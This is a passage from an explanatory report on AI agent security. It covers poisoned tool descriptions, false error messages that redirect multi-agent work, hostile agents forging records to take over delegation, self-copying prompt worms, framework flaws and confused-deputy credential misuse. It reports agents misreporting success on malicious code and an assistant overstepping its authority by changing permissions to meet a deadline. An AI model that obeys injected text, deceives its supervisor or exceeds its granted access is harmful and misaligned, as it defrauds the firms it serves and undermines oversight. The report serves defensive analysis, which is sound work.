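The claim explains the malicious billing note well, but it only partly explains a poisoned tool description. The model also gives outside text too much authority with the description, but that text isn't an output, so labeling outputs would not cover it.

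Malicious code is the clearest counterexample. In the Postmark incident, the attacker would still have received the email even if a label had marked the tool's confirmation as untrusted. Chu's count avoids this problem because it covers only the tool layer, and Chu places malicious packages in the ecosystem layer. But if most attacks with a different cause go into a different layer, the attacks left in the tool layer are uniform largely because of how they were sorted.

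Some attacks that Chu places in the tool layer also fit badly. For example, Chu cites experiments in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87 percent of a set of publicly known software flaws. The danger there is an agent obeying a malicious user, without outside content overriding anyone's instructions. Chu also sometimes writes "every" attack and sometimes "nearly all", and the weaker claim is easier to defend.

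The claim is more useful when limited to attacks that work by persuading the model. After such an attack, a developer should ask which text the model treated as authoritative and how that happened. The claim could be widened to include the impostor's victims, who also trusted something they should not have, but that is true of most fraud and gives no reason to prefer labels on outputs over any other defence.

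### A poisoned tool that never runs

Suppose the firm connects the office assistant to a free currency converter whose description contains a false rule about where payments must go. The owner asks the assistant to pay the caterer. The invoice is in euros, so the model has no reason to use the converter. But it follows the false rule and calls the genuine payment tool with the attacker's account number. The converter never runs, and its code may be harmless.

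Wang and colleagues designed all their attacks to make the agent call a genuine tool. Such calls look less suspicious, and the genuine tool already has permissions that a new one would probably lack. To test how much the attack depends on the model being able to call the poisoned tool, Syed and Yasaei presented the malicious description as catalogue text for a tool that was not available. The attack still succeeded 25.5 percent of the time against agent-trained models and 26.3 percent against general ones, roughly half the rate when the tool was available.

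Frameworks place this attack in different layers. Chu puts poisoned MCP descriptions in the ecosystem layer, where the remedy is to verify components before using them. Xu and Chen put manipulated descriptions in the tool and action layer and recommend lists of permitted tools and checks on their descriptions. *Beyond the Mandate* places the attack in MAESTRO's agent ecosystem layer.

Yang and colleagues place tool poisoning on the server surface, but their own formal rules make that awkward. For a user's prompt *p*, a tool *t* and its response *r*, their rule for a secure server is:

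Execute(*t*) ∧ Yields(*t*, *r*) ⟹ Verified(*t*) ∧ ¬Violates(*p*, *t*, *r*)

Under this rule, a tool that runs and produces a response must be trusted, and the response must not break the safety constraints. The converter never runs, so the rule does not apply to it. The payment tool does run, and it is trusted. The attack more clearly breaks the rule for clients, which requires the tool calls made for a prompt to suit the user's intent.

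These placements lead to different defences, and several plausible ones would fail. Sandboxing the converter would not stop the attack because none of the converter's code runs, and an output filter would have no converter output to check. Removing the converter's permissions would not help either, because the attack relies on the payment tool's permission. Yang and colleagues tested two general guards. One blocked 4.4 percent of poisoned-description attacks, and the other did not cover them.

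The useful controls act on the tool description or on the payment. The program can inspect each description at installation, compare it later with the approved copy, and load only the descriptions that a task needs. Wang and colleagues suggest removing suspicious commands from descriptions and comparing each tool call with the user's request, but they did not test either measure. Here, the comparison could not distinguish the right account number from the wrong one, because the owner named the caterer but gave no number. Checking the number against the firm's contact list would catch the fraud, whether the number came from a description, an email or a stored note.

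### Sandboxes, permissions and signatures

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, network addresses and computing resources a program can use. It can prevent many of the behaviours in MalTool. For example, blocking access to the memory store stops a tool from planting notes there, and a processor limit stops it from using all of the machine's processing power. In Chu's survey, 33 percent of the servers let a running tool contact any outside address, which suggests that many developers don't use a sandbox.

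A sandbox would probably not have stopped the postmark-mcp theft, although Koi Security complained that agents ran the tool without one, because an email tool has to contact the mail service and a blind copy is one more field in the same request. Sandboxes can also leak, as two of the three platforms in MCPSecBench did. And if a tool runs on its supplier's computer, the firm's sandbox can't control what happens to data sent there.

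Least privilege means giving an agent or tool only the permissions that its current task requires. The calendar tool, for example, should have no access to the mailbox. This limits the damage from both a misled model and malicious code. Least privilege is harder to apply to combinations of permitted actions. The office assistant is allowed to read the firm's mail and to send mail, so an attacker can steal correspondence by getting it to do one after the other. Chu calls this "semantic privilege escalation": each call is authorised, but the combined effect exceeds what the owner meant to allow, so a program that checks one call at a time won't detect it.

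Developers can write rules that cover whole sequences of tool calls, but Hu and colleagues point out that it is difficult to make such rules strict enough to prevent attacks without also stopping useful tools from working. If the firm barred the assistant from sending mail after reading any, the assistant could no longer reply to the caterer.

The publisher of a signed package signs each release with a private key, and the installer checks the signature before running the package. The check shows who published the package and that nobody has altered it since. It would help against attackers who tamper with a genuine supplier's release, and against impostors, but only if users know which publisher to expect. A signature doesn't show that the code is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, could have signed every version, including the malicious 1.0.16, with the same valid key.

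Staying on a fixed version would have protected anyone who had installed 1.0.15, but it also means missing later security fixes. Someone also has to review each new version before the firm accepts it, and a single added line is easy to overlook. Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials", an inventory of the agent's code, model weights, prompts and tool servers. With one, the firm could quickly find out whether it was running version 1.0.16, but only after Snyk had published its advisory.

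If the supplier runs the tool on its own server, the firm has no package to sign or hold back. The firm can compare the tool's description with the copy it approved, but the supplier can change the tool's code at any time without changing the description.

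## Orchestration and messages between agents

The office assistant uses its research agent much as it uses a tool on a supplier's server. It sends a request and gets text back. But another agent's reply can also change who does the next piece of work, and agents can mislead one another.

### Two meanings of "orchestration"

In research on agents, orchestration means deciding what acts next, but in MAESTRO's first version, "orchestration attacks" are attacks on systems such as Kubernetes, which starts, stops and distributes containers (packaged programs) across a company's servers. Huang lists them under deployment and infrastructure. These attacks require a way into the servers, while a web page may be enough to mislead a model that coordinates other agents. An analyst who looked up "orchestration" in MAESTRO would find the attacks on container systems and could easily miss the attacks on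 coordinating models.

Orchestration determines which agent acts, while messaging covers what one agent passes to another and how the receiver identifies the sender. The threat model in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives each agent *aᵢ* a role *rᵢ*, a set of permitted tools *Tᵢ* and a trust boundary *Bᵢ*, which here means the list of agents that may send it messages. The research agent, for example, would be permitted to use only web search and could receive messages only from the main assistant. These limits don't control what the main assistant does after reading the research agent's reply.

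That reply can contain both data, which is the content an agent was asked for, and metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) makes this distinction. The caterer's address is data, while a report that the company register wouldn't open is metadata. The main assistant may respond to that report by trying another tool.

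Attackers can exploit the orchestration layer by manipulating the coordinating model into routing work wrongly, or by using an ordinary programming error in the framework, the ready-made software on which developers build agents. Training the model better may help against manipulation, but it doesn't fix the programming error.

### False errors that redirect the work

Triedman and colleagues call their attack control-flow hijacking. In its simplest form, a user asks a group of agents to show the contents of a file. The file-reading agent opens it and finds a fake error message saying that the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The agent reports this to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. The orchestrator treats the error as an obstacle to the user's request and tells a third agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.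 This is another case of the confused deputy, because none of the three agents was malicious and the attacker's request reached the orchestrator as a status report from an agent it trusted.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four OpenAI and Google models. When the attack started from a web page, the agents ran the malicious code in 45 to 64 percent of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. Averaging the per-model results in the same table gives somewhat higher rates, from about 49 to 77 percent. Older prompt injections succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

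Triedman and colleagues present hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection, but it is a form of indirect injection in the broader sense, because the malicious text arrives in content that an agent reads. The low baseline shows that three older templates failed, not that the models resisted injection in general.

The name "control-flow hijacking" also fits some of the results better than others. In one AutoGen setup, the agents took turns in a fixed order, so no message could change who acted next. The attack still succeeded in 58 percent of attempts, by the paper's average. The false error must have influenced the agents through their shared history, so fixing the order of turns would not be a sufficient defence.

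Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably stop the attack. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some with a note not to execute it, and another agent then executed it.

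The office assistant has no agent that runs code, but it has a payment tool. If the research agent reported that a company register would release the caterer's record only after a small fee, the main assistant might request the payment as a step towards its task. These tests used models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but later work has found related weaknesses in much newer ones.

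### A hostile agent inside the group

The agents in those experiments were honest, whereas *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tests what happens when one agent in a system is dishonest. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five simulated systems: a travel planner, a personal assistant, a financial newsroom, a software company and a debate. The core set contains 238 harmful actions, such as deleting files or buying something without permission.

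In the main test, one agent performed its normal role while trying to get another agent to take a harmful action. The researchers excluded cases in which the hostile agent could have taken the action itself. They compared this attack with a direct injection, which appends a command to the user's request, and with a similar command placed in a tool's output. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the six models that faced all three attacks.

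| Model | All systems: hostile agent | All systems: direct injection | All systems: corrupted tool | Personal assistant: hostile agent | Personal assistant: direct injection | Personal assistant: corrupted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 67.6 | 52.0 | 27.5 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Llama 70B | 81.7 | 64.1 | 30.9 | 70.1 | 74.8 | 46.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 58.7 | 57.8 | 37.7 | 53.7 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
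| Command-R | 48.6 | 35.7 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 20.4 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

Across all the systems, the hostile agent was the most effective attacker against every model except Qwen3, where direct injection was ahead by half a point. (The debate has no tools, so the corrupted-tool average covers only four systems.)

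The comparison favours the hostile agent in two ways. Each agent in a system took a turn as the attacker, and an action is counted as achieved in the table if any of them succeeded. The hostile agent could also adapt its messages for up to 50 turns, while the injections used one crude, fixed command. Nöther and colleagues attribute the result to agents being better at manipulation than static text.

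In the personal assistant, the system most like the office assistant, however, direct injection was more effective than the hostile agent against all six models, and corrupted tool output was more effective against four. This is likely because a central planner assigns the work in that system, so a hostile specialist has fewer other agents to influence. For a firm with one main assistant and one research agent, BAD-ACTS is therefore weak evidence that a hostile agent is more dangerous than a malicious email.

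Nöther and colleagues also tried a "guardian" agent that reads the messages between agents and ends the session if it detects an attack. It reduced attack success by 63 percent for Mistral Nemo but only 27 percent for GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models tested.

### Persuading the supervisor

A hostile agent may try to get itself included in work outside its role, which is less visible than taking a harmful action. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this behavior. For example, an outside company's delivery agent might try to see its customer's payments.

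The researchers built a system with a supervisor, nine specialised agents and 188 tasks. During one legitimate task, the malicious agent made a false claim about its role. The supervisor then received two to four unrelated tasks, and the researchers measured how often the malicious agent took part in them by advising the supervisor or taking over the delegation. The table gives these rates as percentages for runs in which every agent used the same model.

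| What the malicious agent did | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a wider role without evidence | 83 | 16 | 52 | 80 | 16 | 1 |
| Forged records of earlier work | 85 | 99 | 69 | 68 | 63 | 53 |
| Pretended that its own task was continuing | 85 | 96 | 68 | 68 | 32 | 26 |
| Misled honest agents into recommending it | 87 | 97 | 70 | 74 | 43 | 35 |
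| Had accomplices refuse work sent to them directly | 64 | 19 | 9 | 39 | 4 | 1 |
| Cited a web page that the attacker controlled | 66 | 79 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 35 |

False evidence usually worked better than a bare claim. Against every model, recommendations from misled colleagues worked better than pressure from accomplices. A more capable supervisor wasn't safer. When Qwen3.8 Flash attacked using only its own messages, it succeeded 73 percent of the time against GPT-5.6-Sol and 32 percent of the time against DeepSeek V4 Flash.

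These figures measure participation rather than harm. The user's tasks usually still succeeded, so an owner might not notice an extra agent reading the firm's payment details. One clue is the number of added tool calls, which averaged 4.43 per task for successful attacks and 0.58 for failed ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested two main defences. The first, an instruction to the supervisor not to accept claims of authority from other agents, cut the success rate of bare claims against GPT-5.6-Sol from 83 to 26 percent. It had little effect on the pretence of a continuing task, and it made the web page attack more successful against that model. The second defence required all task assignments to go through the supervisor. In the attack that used honest colleagues' recommendations, this prevented the malicious agent from taking over delegation, but the agent still influenced the supervisor's choices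 more than 85 percent of the time.

The effect can also outlast the attack if the supervisor has memory. In one illustrative run of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8 Flash, the last of nine attacks came at task 63. The malicious agent's participation kept rising afterwards and peaked at about 67 percent near task 80, because the false claims remained in memory. The exact timing carries little weight because it comes from a single run.

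Zhang and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems need explicit mechanisms to enforce authority. In the office assistant, the program could send only web search tasks to the research agent, regardless of the role the agent claimed or what the main model accepted as true.

### Instructions that spread

A malicious text can reach more agents if it includes an instruction for agents to copy it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes an early example, Morris II, which spread by email. An assistant that retrieved the email leaked data and forwarded the text to another assistant, which did the same.

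*Prompt Infection* (2024) tested self-copying text inside a single multi-agent system. In attacks involving scams, malware and manipulated content, the self-copying text had a 13.92 percent higher success rate than ordinary malicious text with GPT-4o and was 209 percent more effective with GPT-3.5. Restricting agents to "local messaging", where they see only part of the conversation, lowered its success rate by about 20 percent. Under this restriction, ordinary text had trouble getting past two agents. In data theft, however, which already required several agents to do their parts correctly, ordinary text did better on average than self-copying text once there were more than three agents.

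Later attacks copy themselves from agent to agent and persist in memory. In *AgentWorm* (2026), an infected agent guides another through several turns of conversation, retrying if necessary, until the victim saves the malicious text in the instruction file it loads every session. The saved text then makes the victim pass the attack on in shared channels. Gadgil and colleagues had little success getting coding agents to overwrite such files with outside content, but their early trials did not have another agent coax the victim. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spreads between production frameworks through saved files, without human action.

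False information can spread without any of this. Suppose the research agent finds a fake notice that the caterer has changed its name. It tells the main assistant, which saves a note and later passes the new name to a bookkeeping agent. Each agent accurately reports what it read. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* compares this with lawyers who cite a fabricated case in good faith. It also points out that finding and isolating compromised agents can't stop the spread, because none of the receiving agents is compromised. A record of the name's source would at least let someone trace it to the fake notice.

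### Bugs in the framework

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, had a flaw that shows how malicious text can lead to a software error. Programs often convert internal objects into text for storage, which is called serialization, and rebuild them later. LangChain marks its own objects with the key "lc". According to the vulnerability record from NIST, the US standards institute, two LangChain functions failed to neutralise that key when it appeared in ordinary data. When the program later loaded the data, it treated user input containing the key as one of LangChain's own objects.

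The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025) reports a flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that an attacker could reach by using prompt injection to shape a model's response. A filter that looked for persuasive instructions could have missed the attack, because the dangerous part was a data structure. Cyata, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, stresses that agent frameworks may use a firm's most sensitive credentials. NIST rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high. LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

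Attackers could exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents with little programming, without using a model. Langflow lets developers publish a "flow", a sequence of steps for an agent, that visitors can run without logging in. According to MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), the server also accepted a replacement flow from the visitor and ran any code inside it without a sandbox. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore take it over. The record appeared on 20 March 2026, and five days later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. Version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw.

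Langflow's developers had already fixed a similar flaw elsewhere in the program by requiring a login. Because this feature was meant for visitors without accounts, it needed to stop accepting their code instead.

Attackers have exploited at least four other Langflow flaws. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* reports that CISA listed one in May 2025, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) reports that it listed another in July 2026. In August, CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned about a third. On 1 September, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on a fourth. Installing updates promptly and keeping Langflow servers off the public internet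 where possible would protect a firm better than any change to its model.

Messaging code can have the same kind of bug. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that in August IBM disclosed a flaw in the part of Langflow that receives messages from other agents. An outsider might have been able to run code on the server if a developer had switched on that feature and published an agent that needed no login.

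### The Agent2Agent protocol

The Langflow feature uses Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets agents built by different companies work together. Combining A2A with MCP, which connects agents to tools, can create flaws that neither protocol has alone.

*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) describes how the protocol worked in April 2025. An agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's abilities, its address and how to log in. A client agent reads the card and sends a task with an identifying number. The service agent returns progress updates and results, and the client can send more messages under the same number.

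If the office firm replaced its research agent with an outside company's, the main assistant could choose the new agent based on its card. The outside company would write that card, so it carries the same risk as a tool description. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) calls agent descriptions a natural place for injection because the model or program that routes work has to read them. A fraudster could also publish a card in a trusted company's name. Huang and Habler put agent impersonation in layer 3 of MAESTRO (agent frameworks), although Huang had put it in layer 7 less than three months earlier.

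### What a signature proves

Digital signatures help prevent impersonation because a stranger can't forge one without the private key. A valid signature on the research agent's report shows who signed it and that nobody has altered the report since.

The signature doesn't prove that the report is true or safe to act on. Suppose a fraudster sets up a convincing website for a company whose name is one letter away from the caterer's. The research agent finds the site, reports that the company is genuine and signs the report. If the page also contained a malicious instruction and the agent repeated it, the signature would cover that too. Huang and Habler therefore list content checks and signatures as separate defences. They also suggest requiring several trusted agents to endorse a message, but if they had all read the fraudster's website, they could endorse the same false report.

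Proof of identity may even make a bad message more persuasive. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, each labelled with the model it supposedly ran on. One subagent had a risky goal. When another subagent contradicted it, the orchestrator still followed the risky subagent's advice in 72 percent of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrating model and surrounding program. Such contradictions were uncommon, and the risky subagent kept its authority after one in only 760 of 27,826 runs.

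Mao and colleagues then tested two ways of handling the labels, with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The table gives the harm score at the end of the task, where higher is worse.

| Surrounding program | Ordinary labels | Labels proved genuine | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Proving the labels genuine raised the harm score in all three programs, though by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to proof making a label more credible without improving the advice. They recommend hiding labels as the most consistent defence because it improved 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm rose slightly in two of the three programs when labels were hidden. The tests covered only one orchestrating model, so they don't show that signatures usually increase harm.

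A signature is still useful if the program, not the model, determines what the signed message is allowed to do. Once the office assistant's program has verified that a message came from the research agent, it can apply that agent's limits. For example, the message may supply the caterer's address but may not change an account number or start a payment.

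## Credentials

The office assistant's program can refuse a payment requested in another agent's message, but the payment service checks only that a request carries a valid token. To spend the firm's money, an attacker needs either a copy of the token or a way to make the assistant use it.

### Are credentials a layer?

One reason to treat credentials as a separate layer is who controls them. An agent writes its own memories, and a supplier writes its tools' descriptions, but only the service that accepts a credential, or a login server it trusts, can issue one. The issuer can also cancel a credential after a thief has copied it, which nobody can do for a stolen document.

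Hu and colleagues list user credentials as a lasting component of an agent, alongside the model, the memory and the knowledge base. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, calls identity and access management an infrastructure layer that is "still maturing". *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-layer set of protocols for agents from different organisations, with persistent identity as the lowest layer.

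The argument against treating credentials as a separate layer is that attackers take them wherever they are, as a step toward a goal. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes ten attack surfaces in OpenClaw and six stages of an attack. Credential access is one of the stages, between running commands and gaining higher privileges.

Treating credential access only as a stage can hide places where keys are exposed. The study marks it as possible at two of the ten surfaces, OpenClaw's central gateway and the channel between agents, but not at installed plugins and skills, although malicious tools can search for key files. An analyst who relied on the matrix could check the gateway for leaked keys and never look at the skills.

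Storage is also a weaker reason than it seems for treating credentials as a separate layer. According to Hu and colleagues, memory, documents and credentials are often stored in the same file system, with the keys commonly in a plain settings file called .env. A program that can read the assistant's notes may therefore be able to read its keys, and one restriction on file access would protect both. In that case, credentials don't meet Chu's requirement that separate layers need different defences.

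It makes sense to treat issuing and checking credentials as a layer, because this work depends on an assumption that no other part of the system relies on. A payment service, for example, is built on the assumption that anyone who presents a valid token is entitled to whatever the token allows. It makes sense to treat a stored key as an asset of whichever layer holds it.

The distinction affects what a firm monitors. In an opinion piece from a security vendor, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that October 2026 guidance from three US agencies covers monitoring the model, the program around it, the host computer and the network, but not identities and tokens. If a thief used the office assistant's token from another country, all four could look normal at the firm, and the evidence would be in the payment service's records.

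### The confused deputy

An attacker who never obtains the token can still benefit from it by making the office assistant a confused deputy. Leaving aside the owner's approval, this takes five steps:

1. The firm gives the assistant a token for making payments from its account.
2. A stranger, who has no right to spend the firm's money, emails a false account number for the caterer.
3. The model reads the email while working for the owner and writes a payment request containing that number.
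4. The surrounding program attaches the firm's token, as it does to every payment request.
5. The payment service finds the token valid and sends the money.

The token is genuine and never leaves the program that is supposed to hold it. However, the stranger supplied a crucial detail of the request, and the payment service can check only the token's authority, which came from the firm.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists this problem among the risks that carry over directly from ordinary software. It argues that limiting privileges matters at least as much for agents, which work faster and on a larger scale than people.

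An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant built to file requests for access to internal systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried within seconds to change the permission directly instead of filing a request. The article warns against running such an assistant under a shared administrator account, because the change would look legitimate and the log would not record who wanted it.

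### Stealing the key

A thief who copies the token can use it without the assistant, so better model training and stricter checks in the surrounding program won't prevent misuse.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends using two separate protections against credential theft. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works. A proxy, a separate program that adds the credential to each outgoing request, means the agent never holds it. Thakker points out that neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. A proxy that adds a credential to any request will carry out the fourth step of the confused deputy attack for whoever influenced the request.

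The office assistant already works roughly this way, since its program holds the token and keeps it out of the model's input. A malicious email therefore can't cause the model to reveal the token, but it can still cause the model to request a payment. Checking account numbers against the firm's contact list would catch the false number in the email, but a thief with a copied token could bypass the program that runs the check.

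Thakker notes that keeping a proxy's credentials in a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, the logs can't show which agent made a request.

### Four ways to give an agent authority

The damage from either kind of attack depends largely on how the agent got its authority. The table compares four common arrangements, which can overlap. For example, an agent with its own identity may also use delegated tokens.

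| Source of authority | Scope | Lifetime | Revocation | What an attacker inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a local file | Often everything the service offers | Until someone replaces it | Replace the key in every program that uses it | Use of the service from any computer |
| User's own login or session | Everything the user can do | As long as the login or session lasts | End the session or change the password, which also interrupts the user | The user's full access, under the user's name |
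| Delegated token | The permissions the user approved | Often short, but sometimes renewable | Cancel the token and leave the user's login alone | The approved permissions until the token expires or the issuer cancels it |
| Separate agent identity | What the firm assigns to that agent | Set by the firm | Disable that agent alone | The agent's permissions, under the agent's name |

A key stored in a file is the quickest credential to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, explains that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, so any person or program that obtains it can call the service. These keys usually can't be limited to particular actions either. If the office assistant's payment key also worked for refunds and account settings, an attacker who obtained it would have access to those as well.

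Lending the agent a person's login is just as convenient, and it also makes the records unreliable. The firm's logs would attribute every payment to the office manager, whether she requested it or a stranger's email caused it. Thakker rules this option out. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an October 2026 event that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges.

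Delegated tokens let an agent use a service without the user sharing her password with it. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard, the agent's program sends the user to the service's own login page. She logs in and approves a list of permissions, and the service issues a token that the program presents with each later request. MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents.

Ordinary OAuth permissions can be broad. Permission to "make payments", for example, covers payments to anyone, not only the intended recipient. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for one action on one resource. Another, Token Exchange, lets an agent act for a user under its own name, so that the service can record both the user and the agent. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key, and the program must prove with each request that it holds that key, so a thief who copied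 only the token couldn't use it.

Many programs also hold a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Thakker warns that a refresh token stored beside the agent is in effect a long-lived secret. An attacker who steals it can get new access tokens, so limiting each one to an hour gives little protection.

Separate identities make the agent an account holder in its own right. SPIFFE, one standard for this, issues cryptographic identities to running programs. Thakker would give every agent its own identity and, when it performs a task for one person, attach that person's identity to each request. The agent could then do only what both are allowed to do:

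allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions

This rule would stop a junior colleague who has no right to make payments from getting the office assistant to make one. It wouldn't stop a payment requested in the stranger's email, because the program would attribute that request to the owner, who is allowed to pay. Thakker also separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, which would help in both cases if someone else reviewed the proposal.

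### When agents delegate to agents

OAuth was designed for a person who authorises an application to use a service. Zou and colleagues argue that it suits agents poorly, because both parties may be programs, either may exist only briefly, and each needs to verify the other. This objection matters little for the office assistant's own payments, because the assistant acts for a human owner. It matters more if the firm hires an outside company's research agent, which may pass part of the work to a third company's agent.

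InterSAGE would give each agent a signed identity card that separately identifies its developer, its code, the organisation running it and the setting in which it runs. An attacker who took over the organisation's servers could not use the card to pass off different code as the original. As permissions pass from the developer to the organisation and then to a particular session, each stage can remove some but never add any:

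*S*(developer) ⊇ *S*(organisation) ⊇ *S*(session)

The limits are part of the signed credential, so a mistake in a later policy could not restore a permission that an earlier stage had removed. This would keep a subcontracted research agent from gaining permission to make payments. But InterSAGE is a design, and Zou and colleagues leave the detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers. InterSAGE also can't prevent misuse of the permissions that remain, such as the permission to pay that an invoice-paying assistant must still have at the end of the chain.

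### How many keys are exposed?

NIST reports that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, logs and markdown files, the plain text documents in which many agents keep their instructions. It gives no counts, so it is hard for a particular firm to estimate its own risk from the report.

Zou and colleagues cite two figures on related problems from other work. Cisco found security vulnerabilities in 26 percent of the agent skills it analysed, and more than 30,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet. Neither figure measures the share of skills or servers that expose credentials, because a vulnerable skill may contain no key and a reachable copy of OpenClaw may still require a login.

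A direct count of keys would be most useful if it included only working keys and grouped them by what they allow. A search for text that looks like a key also finds expired keys and placeholders from documentation, and a working key may open anything from a weather service to a payroll system.

The firm can check its own assistant more directly by searching the settings file, the instruction file, the saved notes and the logs for anything resembling a key. It can then replace any keys it finds. Deleting them isn't enough, because someone may already have copied them.

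### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole more than $6.3 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly through one of its internal AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's initial incident report.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded tampered software while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. In September, they used a fake recruitment process to infect another employee's work computer.

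On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet engineers' devices. On one device, they found permission to deploy containers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run the script that began the theft. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) adds that they worked from the second engineer's computer with the first engineer's credentials.

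Neither account specifies what the AI tool was authorised to reach or whose credentials it used, the details most relevant to agent security. The tool may have had broad access of its own, which would make it a confused deputy, or the attackers may have used it to exploit access that the infected computer already had. The last step is clearer because the attackers used stolen credentials and did not need AI.

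Tying the first engineer's credentials to that engineer's computer would have blocked their use from the second computer. It might not have prevented the theft, since the attackers controlled both computers and could have used the first instead. A one-day credential copied on 20 October would have been useless by the 29th, but the attackers might have obtained a fresh one from a device they still controlled. Requiring a second person to authorise each deployment would have been harder to get around than either measure.

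Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. The Block also mentions stronger device controls and more AI-based detection of unusual behaviour.

### Where NIST stands

NIST has published questions, principles and general advice on agent identity, but not yet a tested design. Its work began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents and asked for comments.

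Some of their questions are central to the confused deputy problem. They asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove that it is authorized to perform a specific action, and how to tie its identity to the person it acts for. They also asked what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user allowed to see each source may not be allowed to see the combined answer.

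The project focuses on agents inside organisations. It would cover the office assistant, because managing calendars is one of the suggested uses, but might not cover an outside company's research agent. The paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

NIST used the more than 600 responses to the concept paper in its August post, which recommends applying standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE now instead of returning to shared passwords and permanent keys. The post acknowledges that consumer services are harder to protect, because a shop can't control its customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer who has shared a password. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

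*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these principles each agent has an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions are logged in a record it can't alter.

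NIST's defence against the confused deputy combines delegation, least privilege, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST doesn't present any one of these as sufficient alone. For the office assistant, the model can propose a payment, but an ordinary program must decide whether the rules allow it.

NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November, still described the demonstration project as planned.

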